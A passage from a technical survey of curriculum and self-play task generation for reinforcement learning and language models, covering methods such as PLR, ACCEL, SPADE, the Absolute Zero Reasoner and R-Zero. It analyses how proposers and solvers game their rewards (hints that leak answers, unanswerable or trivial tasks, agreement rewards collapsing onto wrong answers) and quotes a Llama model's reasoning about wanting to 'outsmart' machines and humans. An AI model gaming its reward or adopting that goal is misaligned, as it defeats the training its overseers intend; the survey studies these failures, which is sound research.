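*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) reports that trained proposers still usually perform worse than methods that select or edit random environments. Those methods also don't require training an antagonist, which *PACE* (2026) gives as the reason they were introduced. But they depend on random generation to produce useful environments. Mead and colleagues used mazes with a key and a locked door. In most random mazes the solver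 can reach the goal without the key, and the larger the maze, the harder it is to find one that requires the key.

Their method, DEGen, uses a trained proposer again but builds each part of the maze only when the solver first sees it. The proposer can then receive a reward for each part, based on what the solver does next, instead of one reward for the whole maze. It also never gets credit or blame for walls the solver didn't see.

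DEGen estimates regret without an antagonist, using the solver's own prediction of how much reward it can still get. If the prediction is high at some point in an episode and the solver then does worse, a better policy could probably have scored more. These predictions can be too optimistic, so DEGen gives no reward for any maze the solver has never completed. The derivation assumes a deterministic environment. With random outcomes, bad luck would look like a mistake, and the coin flip would again earn a reward.

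In ordinary mazes, DEGen matched the methods that rely on random generation, while a proposer that built the whole maze in advance did much worse than everything else. In the key mazes, DEGen did best, and its lead grew as the training grid widened from 13 squares to 17 and 21. Training with DEGen took about four times as long as with the competing methods.

Other work uses regret without a trained proposer. *Frontier Learning* (2026) uses regret to search the settings of an existing problem generator for language models. *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts* (2024) selects prompts with high estimated regret and writes variations on them, partly because training a proposer directly on regret can be unstable. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) applies the regret objective to a safety problem in which a trained system competently pursues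 the wrong goal in unfamiliar situations.

*SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent counterpart to PAIRED among language models. One model writes a game as a Python program, together with a short hint. It then plays the game 16 times with the hint and 16 times without, and the proposer's basic reward is the difference between the two average scores. The model with the hint replaces PAIRED's antagonist, so there is no second solver to train, and the replacement improves whenever the model does.

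The hint also creates a new way to cheat. The proposer could write the impossible hash task and put the hash in the hint. The model would then succeed every time with the hint and never without it, which gives the largest possible difference but teaches nothing useful. The instructions forbid putting the exact answer in a hint, but a hint could still reveal most of it. The driving teacher that controlled all the cars had a similar unfair advantage.

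In the training runs, the difference made up only 40% of the proposer's reward. The other 60% depended on the success rate without the hint, which earned full marks between 0.4 and 0.6. This second part discourages the hash trick, because a task the model never solves without the hint has a success rate of 0, far below that range.

Liu and colleagues trained models of three sizes. The largest, with 30 billion parameters, improved from 50.2 to 58.3 on average across eight benchmarks in mathematics, science, coding and reasoning. The best alternative with fixed environments reached 53.0. When they replaced the whole proposer reward with one based on how far the success rate differed from its recent average, the score was 55.9. Their mixture did better, but it's unclear how much of the benefit came from regret, because the replacement also removed the band.

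The regret signal was also unreliable in the smaller models, which had 4 and 8 billion parameters. Their measured regret was negative for long stretches, meaning they did worse with the hint than without it, but each still improved by more than five points. This suggests that the hint wasn't a dependable substitute for a stronger solver at those sizes, and that other parts of the system, possibly including the band, accounted for much of the gain.

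The band brings back the problem with random answers. When a coin flip decides whether the model wins a game, the hint is useless and the true regret is zero. But the system measures the success rate over 64 attempts, and for a coin flip this rate would fall between 0.4 and 0.6 about nine times in ten. So the proposer would usually receive the full 60% for a game from which the model learns nothing. Replacing negative differences with zero would add another 0.07 on average, before scaling. These figures, like the earlier 0.44, are calculated from the published reward.

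## Replaying and editing tasks instead of training a proposer

A trained proposer learns to generate whatever tasks its reward favors, including ones that teach the solver nothing. Several methods avoid this by not training a proposer. They generate tasks at random or by making small changes to earlier ones, score them, and train the solver on those that score well. No network learns to exploit the score, but the score still determines what the solver practices, so a bad one can fill the training with useless tasks.

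### POET's score limits

In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) trained simulated two-legged walkers on obstacle courses. POET starts with one walker on flat ground. It then makes small random changes to existing courses, such as widening the gaps or raising the stumps, and gives each new course its own walker.

In POET, a course can produce new ones only after its walker scores at least 200, which usually means reaching the end. A new course joins the collection only if its walker scores between 50 and 300 on it, which rules out courses that are too hard for now or too easy. Among the courses that pass, POET gives priority to those least like earlier ones. It also tries walkers on each other's courses and replaces a course's own walker if another does better.

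The gradual build-up mattered to POET's success. Wang and colleagues took three courses that POET had produced and solved, and trained new walkers directly on each. The best scores from five attempts per course were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6, well below the 230 needed to count as a solution. The new walkers learned to stop in front of obstacles because falling carries a 100-point penalty.

The limits of 50 and 300 suit this walker and its scoring. A designer would have to find new limits for every other kind of task.

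### Prioritized Level Replay

Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, used a more general score, based on how badly the solver predicts its own results. Many solvers have a value network, which estimates the reward still to come. If V is that estimate, the prediction error at one step is

δ = r + γV(next state) − V(current state),

where r is the reward just received and γ is a discount, usually slightly below 1. The original method, PLR, averages the size of these errors over an episode, on the theory that a solver still has something to learn where its predictions are wrong.

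PLR keeps a store of high-scoring environments, which it calls levels. Before each episode it either generates a new level at random or replays one from the store. A stored level's chance of replay is

(1 − ρ) · P_score + ρ · P_stale.

P_score is larger for levels with high scores, P_stale is larger for levels that the solver hasn't played recently, and ρ sets the balance between them. P_stale is needed because scores become outdated as the solver changes. On Procgen, a set of video games with randomly generated levels, PLR combined with the previous best method raised test scores 76% above those from standard training.

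*Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* turned PLR into a method for reducing regret. It replaced the original score with two estimates of regret. The first, positive value loss, counts only the cases where the solver does better than it predicted:

(1/T) · Σₜ max(Σₖ (γλ)ᵏ⁻ᵗ δₖ, 0).

T is the length of the episode, the inner sum runs over the steps from t onward, and λ controls how much later errors count. The second, maximum Monte Carlo, compares the solver's predictions with R_max, the best return it has ever had on that level:

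(1/T) · Σₜ (R_max − V(sₜ)).

The other change was to train only on replayed levels. In this robust version of PLR, the solver still plays new random levels, but only so that the system can score them. A theorem motivates this change. Suppose a fraction q of training uses levels that maximize regret and the rest uses random ones. At equilibrium, the solver's worst-case regret is then within 2(B⁺ − B⁻)(1 − q) of the lowest possible, where B⁺ and B⁻ are the highest and lowest possible returns. If returns run from 0 to 1 and q is one half, the bound allows an extra regret of 1, the largest regret possible, so it guarantees nothing. With no training on random levels, q is 1 and the solver's worst-case regret at equilibrium is the lowest possible.

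The change also helped in practice. On unfamiliar racetracks, the robust version scored 534 and the original scored 408, even though the robust version made half as many updates to its weights.

### ACCEL's edits

PLR finds useful mazes only when random generation happens to produce them. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduced ACCEL, which adds small changes like POET's to PLR. After the solver trains on a stored maze, ACCEL makes a few random edits to it, such as adding a wall or moving the goal. The solver then plays the edited maze without training on it, and ACCEL stores the maze if its positive value loss is high enough. This assumes that similar mazes have similar regret. ACCEL starts from empty rooms, and its mazes become complex as edits accumulate.

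The table compares these methods with PAIRED on environments that the solvers hadn't trained on. The first two rows come from the work on robust PLR and the last two from the work on ACCEL.

| Test | PAIRED | Random generation only | Robust PLR | ACCEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight mazes, success rate | 20% | 40% | 60% | – |
| 20 racetracks, score | 19 | 341 | 534 | – |
| Twelve mazes, success rate | 39% | 62% | 71% | 90% |
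| Six walking courses, score | −2.9 | 61.1 | 102.5 | 202.8 |

The comparison with PAIRED in the third row is approximate because Parker-Holder and colleagues took PAIRED's result from the earlier experiments, where its solver had about 50% more updates. Random generation also beat PAIRED in every row, so much of PAIRED's deficit reflects how hard its proposer is to train. The comparison with random generation is a better measure of what selection adds. The benefit of selection depends on the generator. When *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* allowed 50 walls per maze instead of 25, random mazes were complex enough that solvers trained only on them could solve almost all the test mazes.

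Parker-Holder and colleagues also tried training the editor to make changes that raised the score. Solvers succeeded on 74% of test mazes with the trained editor, 79% with random edits and 58% when new random mazes replaced the edits. The difference between the first two results could be chance, but training the editor brought no visible benefit.

Editing can also narrow the range of tasks. In a small grid world with lava, levels edited from ten starting levels made up a larger share of the high-scoring levels in the store when the store was small and received no new random levels. A larger store with a steady supply of new levels led to better test results.

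### When the score is wrong

Both estimates of regret depend on the solver's predictions. Suppose a task has one decision, a reward of 1 or 0, and a true success probability p. If the solver correctly predicts p, each success beats the prediction by 1 − p, so the expected positive value loss is p(1 − p). If the solver can't tell easy tasks from hard ones and predicts the same value v for all of them, the expected loss becomes p(1 − v), which is highest for tasks it always solves.

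The table shows the results for the five made-up tasks, with v = 1/2 in the rows for constant predictions. These results hold if the solver has succeeded at least once on every task except the impossible one.

| Score | Trivial | Learnable | Hard but learnable | Impossible | Random answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True regret | 0 | 0.5 | 0.875 | 0 | 0 |
| Positive value loss, accurate predictions | 0 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.25 |
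| Positive value loss, constant predictions | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Maximum Monte Carlo, accurate predictions | 0 | 0.5 | 0.875 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Maximum Monte Carlo, constant predictions | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

When predictions are poor, positive value loss ranks the trivial task first, and maximum Monte Carlo scores it the same as the useful ones. The coin flip ties with the learnable task under every estimate.

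Rutherford and colleagues found a similar problem with real scores. They trained a simulated robot to find its way around obstacles using laser range readings. They collected 2,500 random maps, spread evenly over success rates from 0 to 1, and compared each map's scores with its success rate p and with p(1 − p). Maximum Monte Carlo did not correlate with p(1 − p) and had a slight positive correlation with the success rate. Positive value loss correlated weakly with p(1 − p), but it was so noisy that maps the robot had already mastered ranked alongside useful ones. The researchers suspect that the robot predicts its results badly because it sees only part of each map.

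They conclude that the estimates follow success rate rather than regret, though their plots don't directly compare the scores with true regret. On a solvable map, true regret is roughly 1 − p, so a score that rises with the success rate should fall as regret rises. However, they report only a slight correlation for maximum Monte Carlo.

The contents of the stores are stronger evidence. Averaged over training, solvers succeeded 84–85% of the time on the levels in PLR's store and 94–97% of the time on those in ACCEL's. The average p(1 − p) was 0.01 or 0.02, out of a maximum of 0.25. So these systems mostly stored easy problems, even though they had no proposer with an incentive to write them.

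Rutherford and colleagues' alternative, Sampling for Learnability, scores tasks by the solver's measured success rate, p, instead of by predictions. In the robot task, it regularly ran the solver on 5,000 random maps and trained on the 100 with the highest p(1 − p). The selected maps had an average success rate of 59% and an average p(1 − p) of 0.22. Rutherford and colleagues then tested the solvers on 10,000 solvable maps. All the methods had similar averages over the full set, but Sampling for Learnability did better than PLR, ACCEL and random generation on the maps where each solver did worst. PLR and ACCEL also improved when they used p(1 − p) as their score, which suggests that their original scores limited their performance more than replay or editing did.

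When all the available maps were solvable, selecting by 1 − p did about as well as selecting by p(1 − p), so regret seems to be a good target in this task when the system can measure it. Selecting by 1 − p did badly when some maps were impossible, because it picked those. Rutherford and colleagues also tried giving the same score to every level that the solver sometimes solved and sometimes failed. This beat PLR and ACCEL but not p(1 − p), so removing levels that the solver always solved or always failed accounts for part of the gain.

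Measuring success rates takes extra rollouts. In the robot task these added little time because the simulator runs thousands of maps in parallel. Training took about 46 minutes, compared with 42 for ACCEL. The rollouts would take longer with a language model that has to write a long answer each time. Rutherford and colleagues also limit the method to deterministic tasks that end in success or failure, which excludes the coin flip.

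### Regret that training can't reduce

Selecting tasks by regret can favor the wrong ones even when regret is measured exactly. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a T-shaped maze. The goal is at the end of one arm, and the solver can't see which. The solver scores 1 for choosing the correct arm and −1 for choosing the wrong one.

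The best policy in each T-maze is to turn toward the goal, left in one and right in the other, and it scores 1. But the mazes look identical to the solver, so it can only guess, and its average score is 0. Its regret is 1 in both mazes, and no amount of training can reduce the larger of the two below 1. If the system can also choose ordinary mazes, where the maximum score is 0.9, regret in these can't exceed 0.9, so a rule that selects the maze with the highest regret keeps choosing the T-mazes. The solver then gets little or no practice on ordinary mazes, which it could learn to solve.

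Each T-maze has a policy that always succeeds, so a learner that fails only because it lacks information still has regret, as if it could improve. The coin flip has no regret because no policy can predict it.

Selecting by p(1 − p) would also favor the T-mazes as long as the solver guessed. But if the solver began always turning left, its success rates would be 1 and 0, and both mazes would score zero. Regret in the right-hand maze would rise to 2, so a regret-based rule would select that maze and push the solver back toward guessing.

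Beukman and colleagues tested the problem with exact regret as the score, so estimation errors can't explain the results. In one game, the solver chooses among 64 levers, one of which is correct. The system decides whether to show the solver the correct lever, and multiplies the rewards of 1 and −1 by ten when it doesn't. A random guess has a regret of about 19.7 when the correct lever is hidden, while regret can't exceed 2 when it is visible. Robust PLR trained almost entirely on hidden levers. The solver learned to guess hidden levers correctly about one time in 64, the best possible rate, but it failed when the correct lever was visible.

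Their repair, ReMiDi, works in stages.

1. Train on the levels with the highest regret for a fixed period, as robust PLR does.
2. Start a new store that excludes any level the solver can't tell apart from those in earlier stores.
3. Train on the new store, but update the solver only in situations that couldn't have occurred in the earlier levels. This roughly preserves what it learned there.
4. Repeat for a few rounds.

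In the lever game, the first stage covers the hidden levers and the second covers the visible ones. The final solver always chose correctly when it could see the answer. If each stage reaches equilibrium, the solver keeps the lowest possible worst-case regret, and its worst-case regret on the remaining levels never increases from one stage to the next.

Beukman and colleagues designed their experiments to produce this problem and note that it rarely mattered in earlier benchmarks. Often one policy can do well on every level, and inaccurate estimates of regret may also keep a system from settling on the hopeless levels. ReMiDi also has to know which levels look the same to the solver. The researchers could compute this exactly in their test environments, but doing so would be difficult in most others.

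### What the generator can't produce

A selection method can only choose from the tasks its generator makes. POET's courses vary only in the height of stumps, the width of gaps, the height and number of steps, and the roughness of the ground, each up to a fixed maximum, so its walkers will never encounter a moving obstacle, however long it runs.

Parker-Holder and colleagues trained walkers with a version of ACCEL whose courses never included stairs. The walkers later completed 44% of courses with stumps, 61% with gaps and 73% with rough ground, but only 12% with stairs. The missing practice probably explains only part of the low stairs score, since stairs also gave the lowest scores when training included them.

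Rare tasks are almost as hard to reach. If one random maze in a million were useful, a system that scored 5,000 mazes per round would find a useful one about every 200 rounds. Edits help only if the intermediate versions also score well enough to stay in the store. For example, a locked door across the only route makes a maze impossible until another edit adds a key, so the maze would probably survive only if the key were added first.

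Recent work applies selection to other generators. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) still uses PLR's replay rule, with prediction error as a simple score. In work on language models, *Frontier Learning* is limited, like POET, by its reliance on an existing generator. Deng and colleagues' method is closer to ACCEL, with a frozen language model making the edits. GRPO has no value network, so a system that trains with it can't compute positive value loss or maximum Monte Carlo without adding one, but it can compute a success rate from the rollouts it already samples for training.

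A language model can change a problem in many more ways than a program that adds and removes walls can, including by leaving out a fact that the solver needs. Two problems could then have the same wording but different marked answers, like the T-mazes, and a solver that guessed evenly between the two answers would give both problems the highest possible p(1 − p).

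## Checking proposed problems and their answers

A program that edits mazes can only produce mazes, but a language model can write anything, including a problem with a missing condition, contradictory assumptions or no answer. If the system also can't mark answers reliably, it labels a flawed problem with a wrong answer, and the solver trains toward that answer. A system that uses a language model to propose problems therefore has to establish whether each problem is well posed and what its answer is.

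### Problems made from programs

The Absolute Zero Reasoner uses a Python interpreter to check both the proposed problems and their answers. Zhao and colleagues build every task from a triplet (p, i, o), where p is a program, i is an input and o is the output of running p on i. The three types of task differ in which part the solver has to supply.

- Deduction: the solver sees the program and the input and predicts the output.
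- Abduction: the solver sees the program and the output and finds an input. Any input that produces the output counts, since several may do so.
- Induction: the solver sees some input–output pairs and a short description, and writes a program that fits them. The system holds back half of the pairs for the test, so a program that merely lists the visible answers fails.

For deduction and abduction, the proposer writes only the program and the input, and the interpreter computes the output, so the proposer doesn't have to know the answer. For induction, the system picks a program from an earlier task, and the proposer writes new inputs and the description.

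A proposed program has to pass three checks.

1. It runs on the input without an error and returns something.
2. It uses none of the modules on a banned list, which covers random numbers, dates and times, hashing, parallel processing and parts of the operating system.
3. It gives the same output on two runs.

The banned list rules out the easiest ways to write two of the five made-up tasks, the coin flip and the cryptographic hash. But the proposer could still write a hash function from scratch, and that program would pass all three checks.

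Running a program twice is also a weak test of whether its answer is fixed. A program that returns a coin flip would pass half the time if the banned list didn't stop it. The published code makes both runs within one Python session. Python's built-in hash function needs no import, and by default it gives a piece of text the same value throughout a session but a different one after a restart. A program that relies on it can pass the check with an output the solver can't predict.

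Training starts from a single triplet, whose program returns its input unchanged. The untrained model then writes the first entries in the store of past tasks. When the proposer must write a program, the system shows it six tasks from the store and prompts it to write something different. The store also supplies the programs for induction and fills batches that have too few new tasks. Replacing the six examples with a fixed prompt lowered the average mathematics score of one 7-billion-parameter model from 38.4 to 33.1, and its coding score by about one point.

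### What the Absolute Zero Reasoner gained

Zhao and colleagues tested the trained models on three coding benchmarks and six mathematics benchmarks. The table shows average scores before and after training.

| Starting model | Coding | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.0 → 55.2 | 27.5 → 38.4 | 39.8 → 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3B | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7B | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 | 40.2 → 50.4 |
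| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14B | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 | 40.1 → 53.3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 | 16.0 → 19.2 |

The 7B coding model scored 50.4, beating the best earlier result in the comparison, 48.6, from a model trained on 57,000 human-curated problems. The gains in mathematics are more surprising, because all the training tasks were about programs. Earlier models trained by reinforcement learning on human-written coding problems had gained only 0.65 points in mathematics on average. That comparison is a little unfair, since most of them started from a version of Qwen that was already much better at mathematics. But the two that started from the same 7B coding model gained 3.6 and 4.6 points, still far less than the 15.2 points gained here.

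Some of the improvement probably comes from bringing out abilities the models already had. Qwen's own instruction-tuned version of the first model in the table scores 46.7 overall, almost the same as the 46.8 from training on self-generated tasks. Individual benchmarks can also be small, such as the AIME exams in the test, which have 30 questions each, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points.

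The interpreter checks tasks and answers but not the reasoning in between. One response from the Llama version included the aim to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues flag this as a safety concern that their method does not resolve.

### Majority votes instead of an interpreter

Most mathematics problems in ordinary language can't be run as programs, so R-Zero, from Huang and colleagues, checks answers using the solver's own votes. The proposer and solver start as copies of one model.

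1. The proposer trains for five steps while the solver is frozen. Its reward is highest when half of the solver's ten answers to a question agree.
2. The proposer writes 8,000 questions, and the solver answers each one ten times to give it a majority-vote label.
3. The admission gate keeps questions whose label received between three and seven votes.
4. The solver trains for 15 steps on these questions and earns 1 for each answer that matches the label.

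Ten identical answers are usually the best sign that a label is right, but in this design the proposer gets no reward for a question that produces them, and the gate removes the question. The proposer learns to write questions that produce disagreement, where the most common answer is less reliable.

Label accuracy fell in every round. Huang and colleagues measured it twice, treating GPT-4o's answers as correct in one analysis and Gemini's in another. The scores are averages over seven mathematics benchmarks for a 4-billion-parameter model.

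| Round | Labels correct, GPT-4o | Labels correct, Gemini | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 42.6 |
| 1 | 79% | 71.0% | 48.1 |
| 2 | 69% | 56.2% | 48.4 |
| 3 | 63% | 48.8% | 49.1 |
| 4 | – | 42.2% | 46.5 |

The two analyses differ by up to 14 points, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but both show a steep decline. Part of the decline is due to harder questions. When graded against GPT-4o's answers, the solver from the first round got 59% of the first round's questions right, but only 47% of the third round's.

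Most of the gain came in the first round, when the labels were best, but the score still rose slightly in the third round, when about half the labels were wrong according to Gemini. Huang and colleagues argue that wrong labels can't be the only cause of the later fall, because a 0.6-billion-parameter model began to decline after a round with 70.6% correct labels, while the 4-billion model kept improving through a round with 48.8%. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the smaller model lost only 0.2 points in the next round, when 53.4% of its labels were correct. But a 1.7-billion model lost two points in a round with 52.2% correct labels, so there does seem to be no single accuracy below which training fails. Huang and colleagues suggest that training only on their own output may also harm the models, since it can reduce variety and amplify biases.

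Using one network for both roles made the labels worse. Label accuracy fell from 63.4% in the first round to 32.6% in the third, and the mathematics score declined from the second round on. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote.

*When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) ran R-Zero for 15 rounds. Accuracy peaked in the fourth round and declined through the last. Four common warning signs, including reward variance and variety of wording, fluctuated without showing that anything was wrong.

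### Questions with no right answer

A label can also be wrong because the question has no right answer. *Questioning the Questions* used GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, to judge a sample of 200 questions from each of five R-Zero rounds. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5% to 39.5% over the five rounds. Among the fifth-round questions that passed the gate, only 27.6% were valid.

So the gate made the mixture worse. It removes the ambiguous questions that scatter the answers widely, as Huang and colleagues expected, but it also removes questions on which nearly all the answers agree, and those are more likely to be valid. The gate still helped overall in R-Zero's own tests, where removing it lowered the mathematics score from 49.1 to 47.4.

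A repair experiment in *Questioning the Questions* gives better evidence that invalid questions harm training. GPT-5.6 Sol repaired the 507 invalid questions in a set of 1,273, changing their difficulty as little as possible. Before training, the model averaged 46.2 in mathematics. Training on the original set raised this only to 46.5, while training on the repaired set raised it to 49.9. Because a stronger model made the repairs, they might also have improved the questions in other ways, but both runs used the same reward.

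The same work introduced R-Quest, which trains the solver before self-play to answer "INVALID" when it finds a flaw in a question and penalizes it for rejecting good ones. During self-play, the solver checks each new question nine times. If more than half of the responses reject the question, the system drops it and gives the proposer a negative reward. After ten rounds, R-Quest scored 5.8 points above the untrained model, while R-Zero scored 11.6 points below it. R-Quest also penalizes repeated questions, so the difference can't be attributed to the validity check alone. R-Quest needs GPT-5.6 Sol to annotate the solver's first training examples, so the system no longer starts without outside help.

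Other filters use the solver's answers to detect bad questions. *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) rewords each question and discards it if the answer changes, since a changed answer usually means the question has more than one reading. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) requires the most common answer to be clearly ahead of the second. This would reject a question whose two natural readings split the vote evenly, which R-Zero's gate would accept. But the paper acknowledges that its filter measures agreement rather than correctness, so a mistake that most rollouts share can still pass. Such a mistake could also survive the rewording test in *On-Policy Self-Training*.

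### Switching off the gate and the answer key

R-Zero has no interpreter to reject bad questions or mark answers, so its decline doesn't show which missing check matters more. Pu and colleagues separated the effects of the two checks by varying three things in their Python loop, which does have an interpreter.

The gate was either strict, admitting only programs with repeatable output, or off, admitting any response the system could parse. The solver's reward either depended on whether its answer matched the interpreter's output, or was the share of the 16 rollouts that gave the same answer. The proposer's reward was always 1 − s, where s measured agreement with either the interpreter's output or the output that the proposer claimed for its own program.

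The table shows accuracy on held-out problems for seven of the eight combinations. The last column comes from a second experiment in a much simpler programming language.

| Proposer's reward based on | Solver's reward based on | Gate | Python | Small language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| Interpreter | Interpreter | Strict | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Interpreter | Agreement | Strict | 0.67 | 0.63 |
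| Own claim | Agreement | Strict | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Interpreter | Interpreter | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Own claim | Interpreter | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Interpreter | Agreement | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Own claim | Agreement | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

In Python, every run with the gate improved greatly, while every run without it collapsed. The runs without the gate also got worse at two tasks outside training, finding inputs and writing code. No run combined a strict gate with a solver marked by the interpreter and a proposer that relies on its own claims. That combination would probably have succeeded, since a run with even less access to the interpreter did.

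### Two ways to collapse

Solvers rewarded for agreement collapsed because they could earn the reward by agreeing on any answer, right or wrong. Suppose ten of the 16 rollouts end in 7 and six end in 9. Each 7 earns 10/16 and each 9 earns 6/16, for an average of 0.53. The update makes 7 more likely because its reward is above the average, and 9 less likely because its reward is below it, whichever is correct. Once all 16 agree, every rollout earns 1, so the update is zero and can't correct a wrong answer. Within about 200 steps, these solvers were earning nearly the full reward with almost no correct answers.

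With the gate on, the same reward worked almost as well as having the interpreter mark the answers, presumably because correct traces of a clean program all end at the same answer, while mistakes tend to differ. The most common answer can therefore be right even when most answers are wrong.

Solvers marked by the interpreter collapsed for a different reason. Their training pool filled with programs whose output depended on incidental details. Pu and colleagues conclude that the marks on such programs carried no useful information. That would explain why the solver stopped learning, but it is less clear why accuracy fell from 14% to under 1%.

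The second experiment tested this account. The small language has 15 operators, such as addition and comparison, and two whole-number variables. An expression either produces one whole number or fails, for instance by dividing by zero, so its output can't be ambiguous. Without the gate, solvers whose answers were marked by the interpreter stayed near their starting accuracy, and solvers rewarded for agreement still fell below it.

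An expression that fails has no correct answer, which may explain the difference. If the interpreter grades the attempts, all of them presumably score 0 and GRPO makes no update. An agreement reward still gives credit to rollouts that agree on a number. So a reward based on the interpreter can make invalid tasks harmless in this language, though not in Python, where answers to an ambiguous program are still graded.

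### A proposer that knows the answers

Pu and colleagues also found that, with the gate off and the solver rewarded for agreement, training collapsed sooner when the proposer's reward came from the interpreter than when it came from the proposer's own claims. They call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. Their explanation is that the interpreter's feedback leads the proposer to write clean, well-structured programs, and rollouts reach a consensus most easily on those. The solver gets no signal about whether the consensus is right, so cleaner tasks hasten the collapse.

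This explanation is hard to reconcile with the gated runs. The gate also favors clean programs, and agreement on those led to 67% accuracy, so clean tasks alone can't cause the collapse, though they might speed it up once other tasks have started it. The final scores in the small language also show the opposite pattern, at 0.38 with the interpreter-based proposer and 0.18 with the other. The faster collapse in Python seems to be based on one run of each kind, so it is the least certain of the findings.

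### A gate that leaks

Real gates make mistakes, so Pu and colleagues also tested gates that let through a fixed share of the programs that failed the check. The proposer relied on its own claims, and the solver was rewarded for agreement.

The effects of the leak appeared in training before they appeared in tests. With a leak of 5%, the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy on training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on held-out problems barely moved, from 0.674 to 0.668. Held-out accuracy was still 0.651 with a leak of 20%, but fell to 0.004 at 40%. Even at 40%, the score on a broader test that mixed in other kinds of problem was 0.329, slightly above its starting level of 0.313. The broader average alone would not have revealed the collapse on the task that the model was practicing.

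Checking errors seem to do more harm in self-play than in training on a fixed set of problems. Pu and colleagues cite a theoretical result that training with a noisy verifier is harmful only when the verifier accepts wrong answers more often than right ones. Their leaking gate always admitted valid programs more often than invalid ones, yet training collapsed. They attribute the collapse to feedback, because a bad task in the pool also changes what the proposer writes next.

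The strict gate also had a drawback. Late in training, it admitted fewer than 1% of proposals to the pool, and the solver stopped improving once it had exhausted the stored tasks. Loosening the gate didn't help. In one run, the gate was strict for 150 steps and then leaked 5%. By step 500, the solver's accuracy was 0.481, compared with 0.686 when the gate stayed strict. This is odd because a 5% leak from the start had done almost no harm. Either late leaks are worse than early ones or results vary a lot by chance, and it would take repeated runs to tell which.

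### Does the gate matter more than the reward?

Pu and colleagues conclude that stability depends on the gate, not the reward. Their Python results support this for the rewards they tried, but those rewards differ only in where the correct answer comes from. Every proposer earned 1 − s, which rewarded unanswerable programs once the gate was gone. The Absolute Zero Reasoner gives such tasks a reward of 0 and proposals that fail its checks −1. Nobody has tested whether such a reward would prevent the collapse without a gate.

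The results with the small language also contradict the broad version of the claim, because without a gate, whether accuracy held steady or fell depended on the reward. Pu and colleagues reply that the language itself acts as a gate, since it rules out ambiguous output. That is reasonable, but the claim is then about whether the tasks are well posed, however the designer achieves that. The evidence also comes from one 4-billion-parameter model and two versions of one kind of task. The accuracy figures for the small language rest on 150 test problems per run, so differences of a few points between them could be chance.

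Other work supports the narrower claim that no reward makes up for a pool full of badly posed tasks. Repairing R-Zero's invalid questions improved the solver without changing the reward. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) filters the programs and labels each one with an interpreter, without training its proposer. This roughly doubled a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a new exam. Neither result shows that the reward is unimportant once the tasks are valid. The trivial task and the hand-written hash function both pass a strict validity check, and only the reward discourages them.

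### Proofs instead of test cases

Running a program in an interpreter shows what it does on one input, but not whether it is correct on every input. This matters when the solver's task is to write code. Most systems check code with a handful of tests, and a wrong program can pass them all. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses formal verification instead. The proposer writes a specification, which states precisely which inputs a function accepts and what must be true of its output. The solver writes a program in Rust and a proof that it meets the specification, and a tool called Verus checks the proof. If Verus accepts the proof, the program meets the specification for every permitted input.

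Verus sometimes rejects a correct program because it can't complete the proof. GRPO would then push the solver away from a correct answer. To avoid this, Wilf and colleagues train the solver only to imitate accepted solutions, so a wrong rejection only removes a usable training example.

The frozen proposer receives a prompt with 12 earlier specifications, each labelled easy, medium, hard or impossible according to the solver's latest success rate, and an instruction to write a new one at a chosen level. This controls difficulty only loosely. The solver's average success rate was 55% on specifications meant to be easy and 36% on those meant to be hard.

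Starting from 274 specifications, the method trained a 3-billion-parameter model that solved 25.3% of the problems in one unfamiliar benchmark on the first attempt, and 16.2% in another. The same training without new specifications reached 11.0% on both. When Wilf and colleagues trained on all the solver's attempts instead of only the verified ones, the scores fell to 11.3% and 7.8%, eliminating the benefit of the extra problems. Removing the difficulty labels from the prompt lowered the average over all tests by only about 6%. Verus also screened the specifications, and fewer than half of the distinct ones were well formed. Dropping this screen didn't affect accuracy, because malformed specifications can't be solved, but it doubled the computation used for attempts.

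A proof only shows that a program meets its specification, which can be poor. If the specification requires a sorting function to return a list in order, but not to keep the original items, a program that always returns an empty list meets the specification. If its conditions on the input contradict each other, no input satisfies them and every program passes. The reward for difficulty can discourage such specifications because they are easy to satisfy, but Verus does not reject them. *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* (2026) describes a similar weakness in ordinary tests. It cites a finding that tests written after the code copy its mistakes, so they catch 14% of its faults, while independently written tests catch 25%.

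### A model that marks its own answers

When neither an interpreter nor a proof checker is available, a designer can ask a language model whether an answer looks right. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested what happens when a solver trains on such judgments. The experiment had no proposer and used a fixed set of school word problems. A 4-billion-parameter model answered each problem, judged its own answers, and trained to prefer those it had accepted. Zhou hid the correct answers from the model and used them only to audit it.

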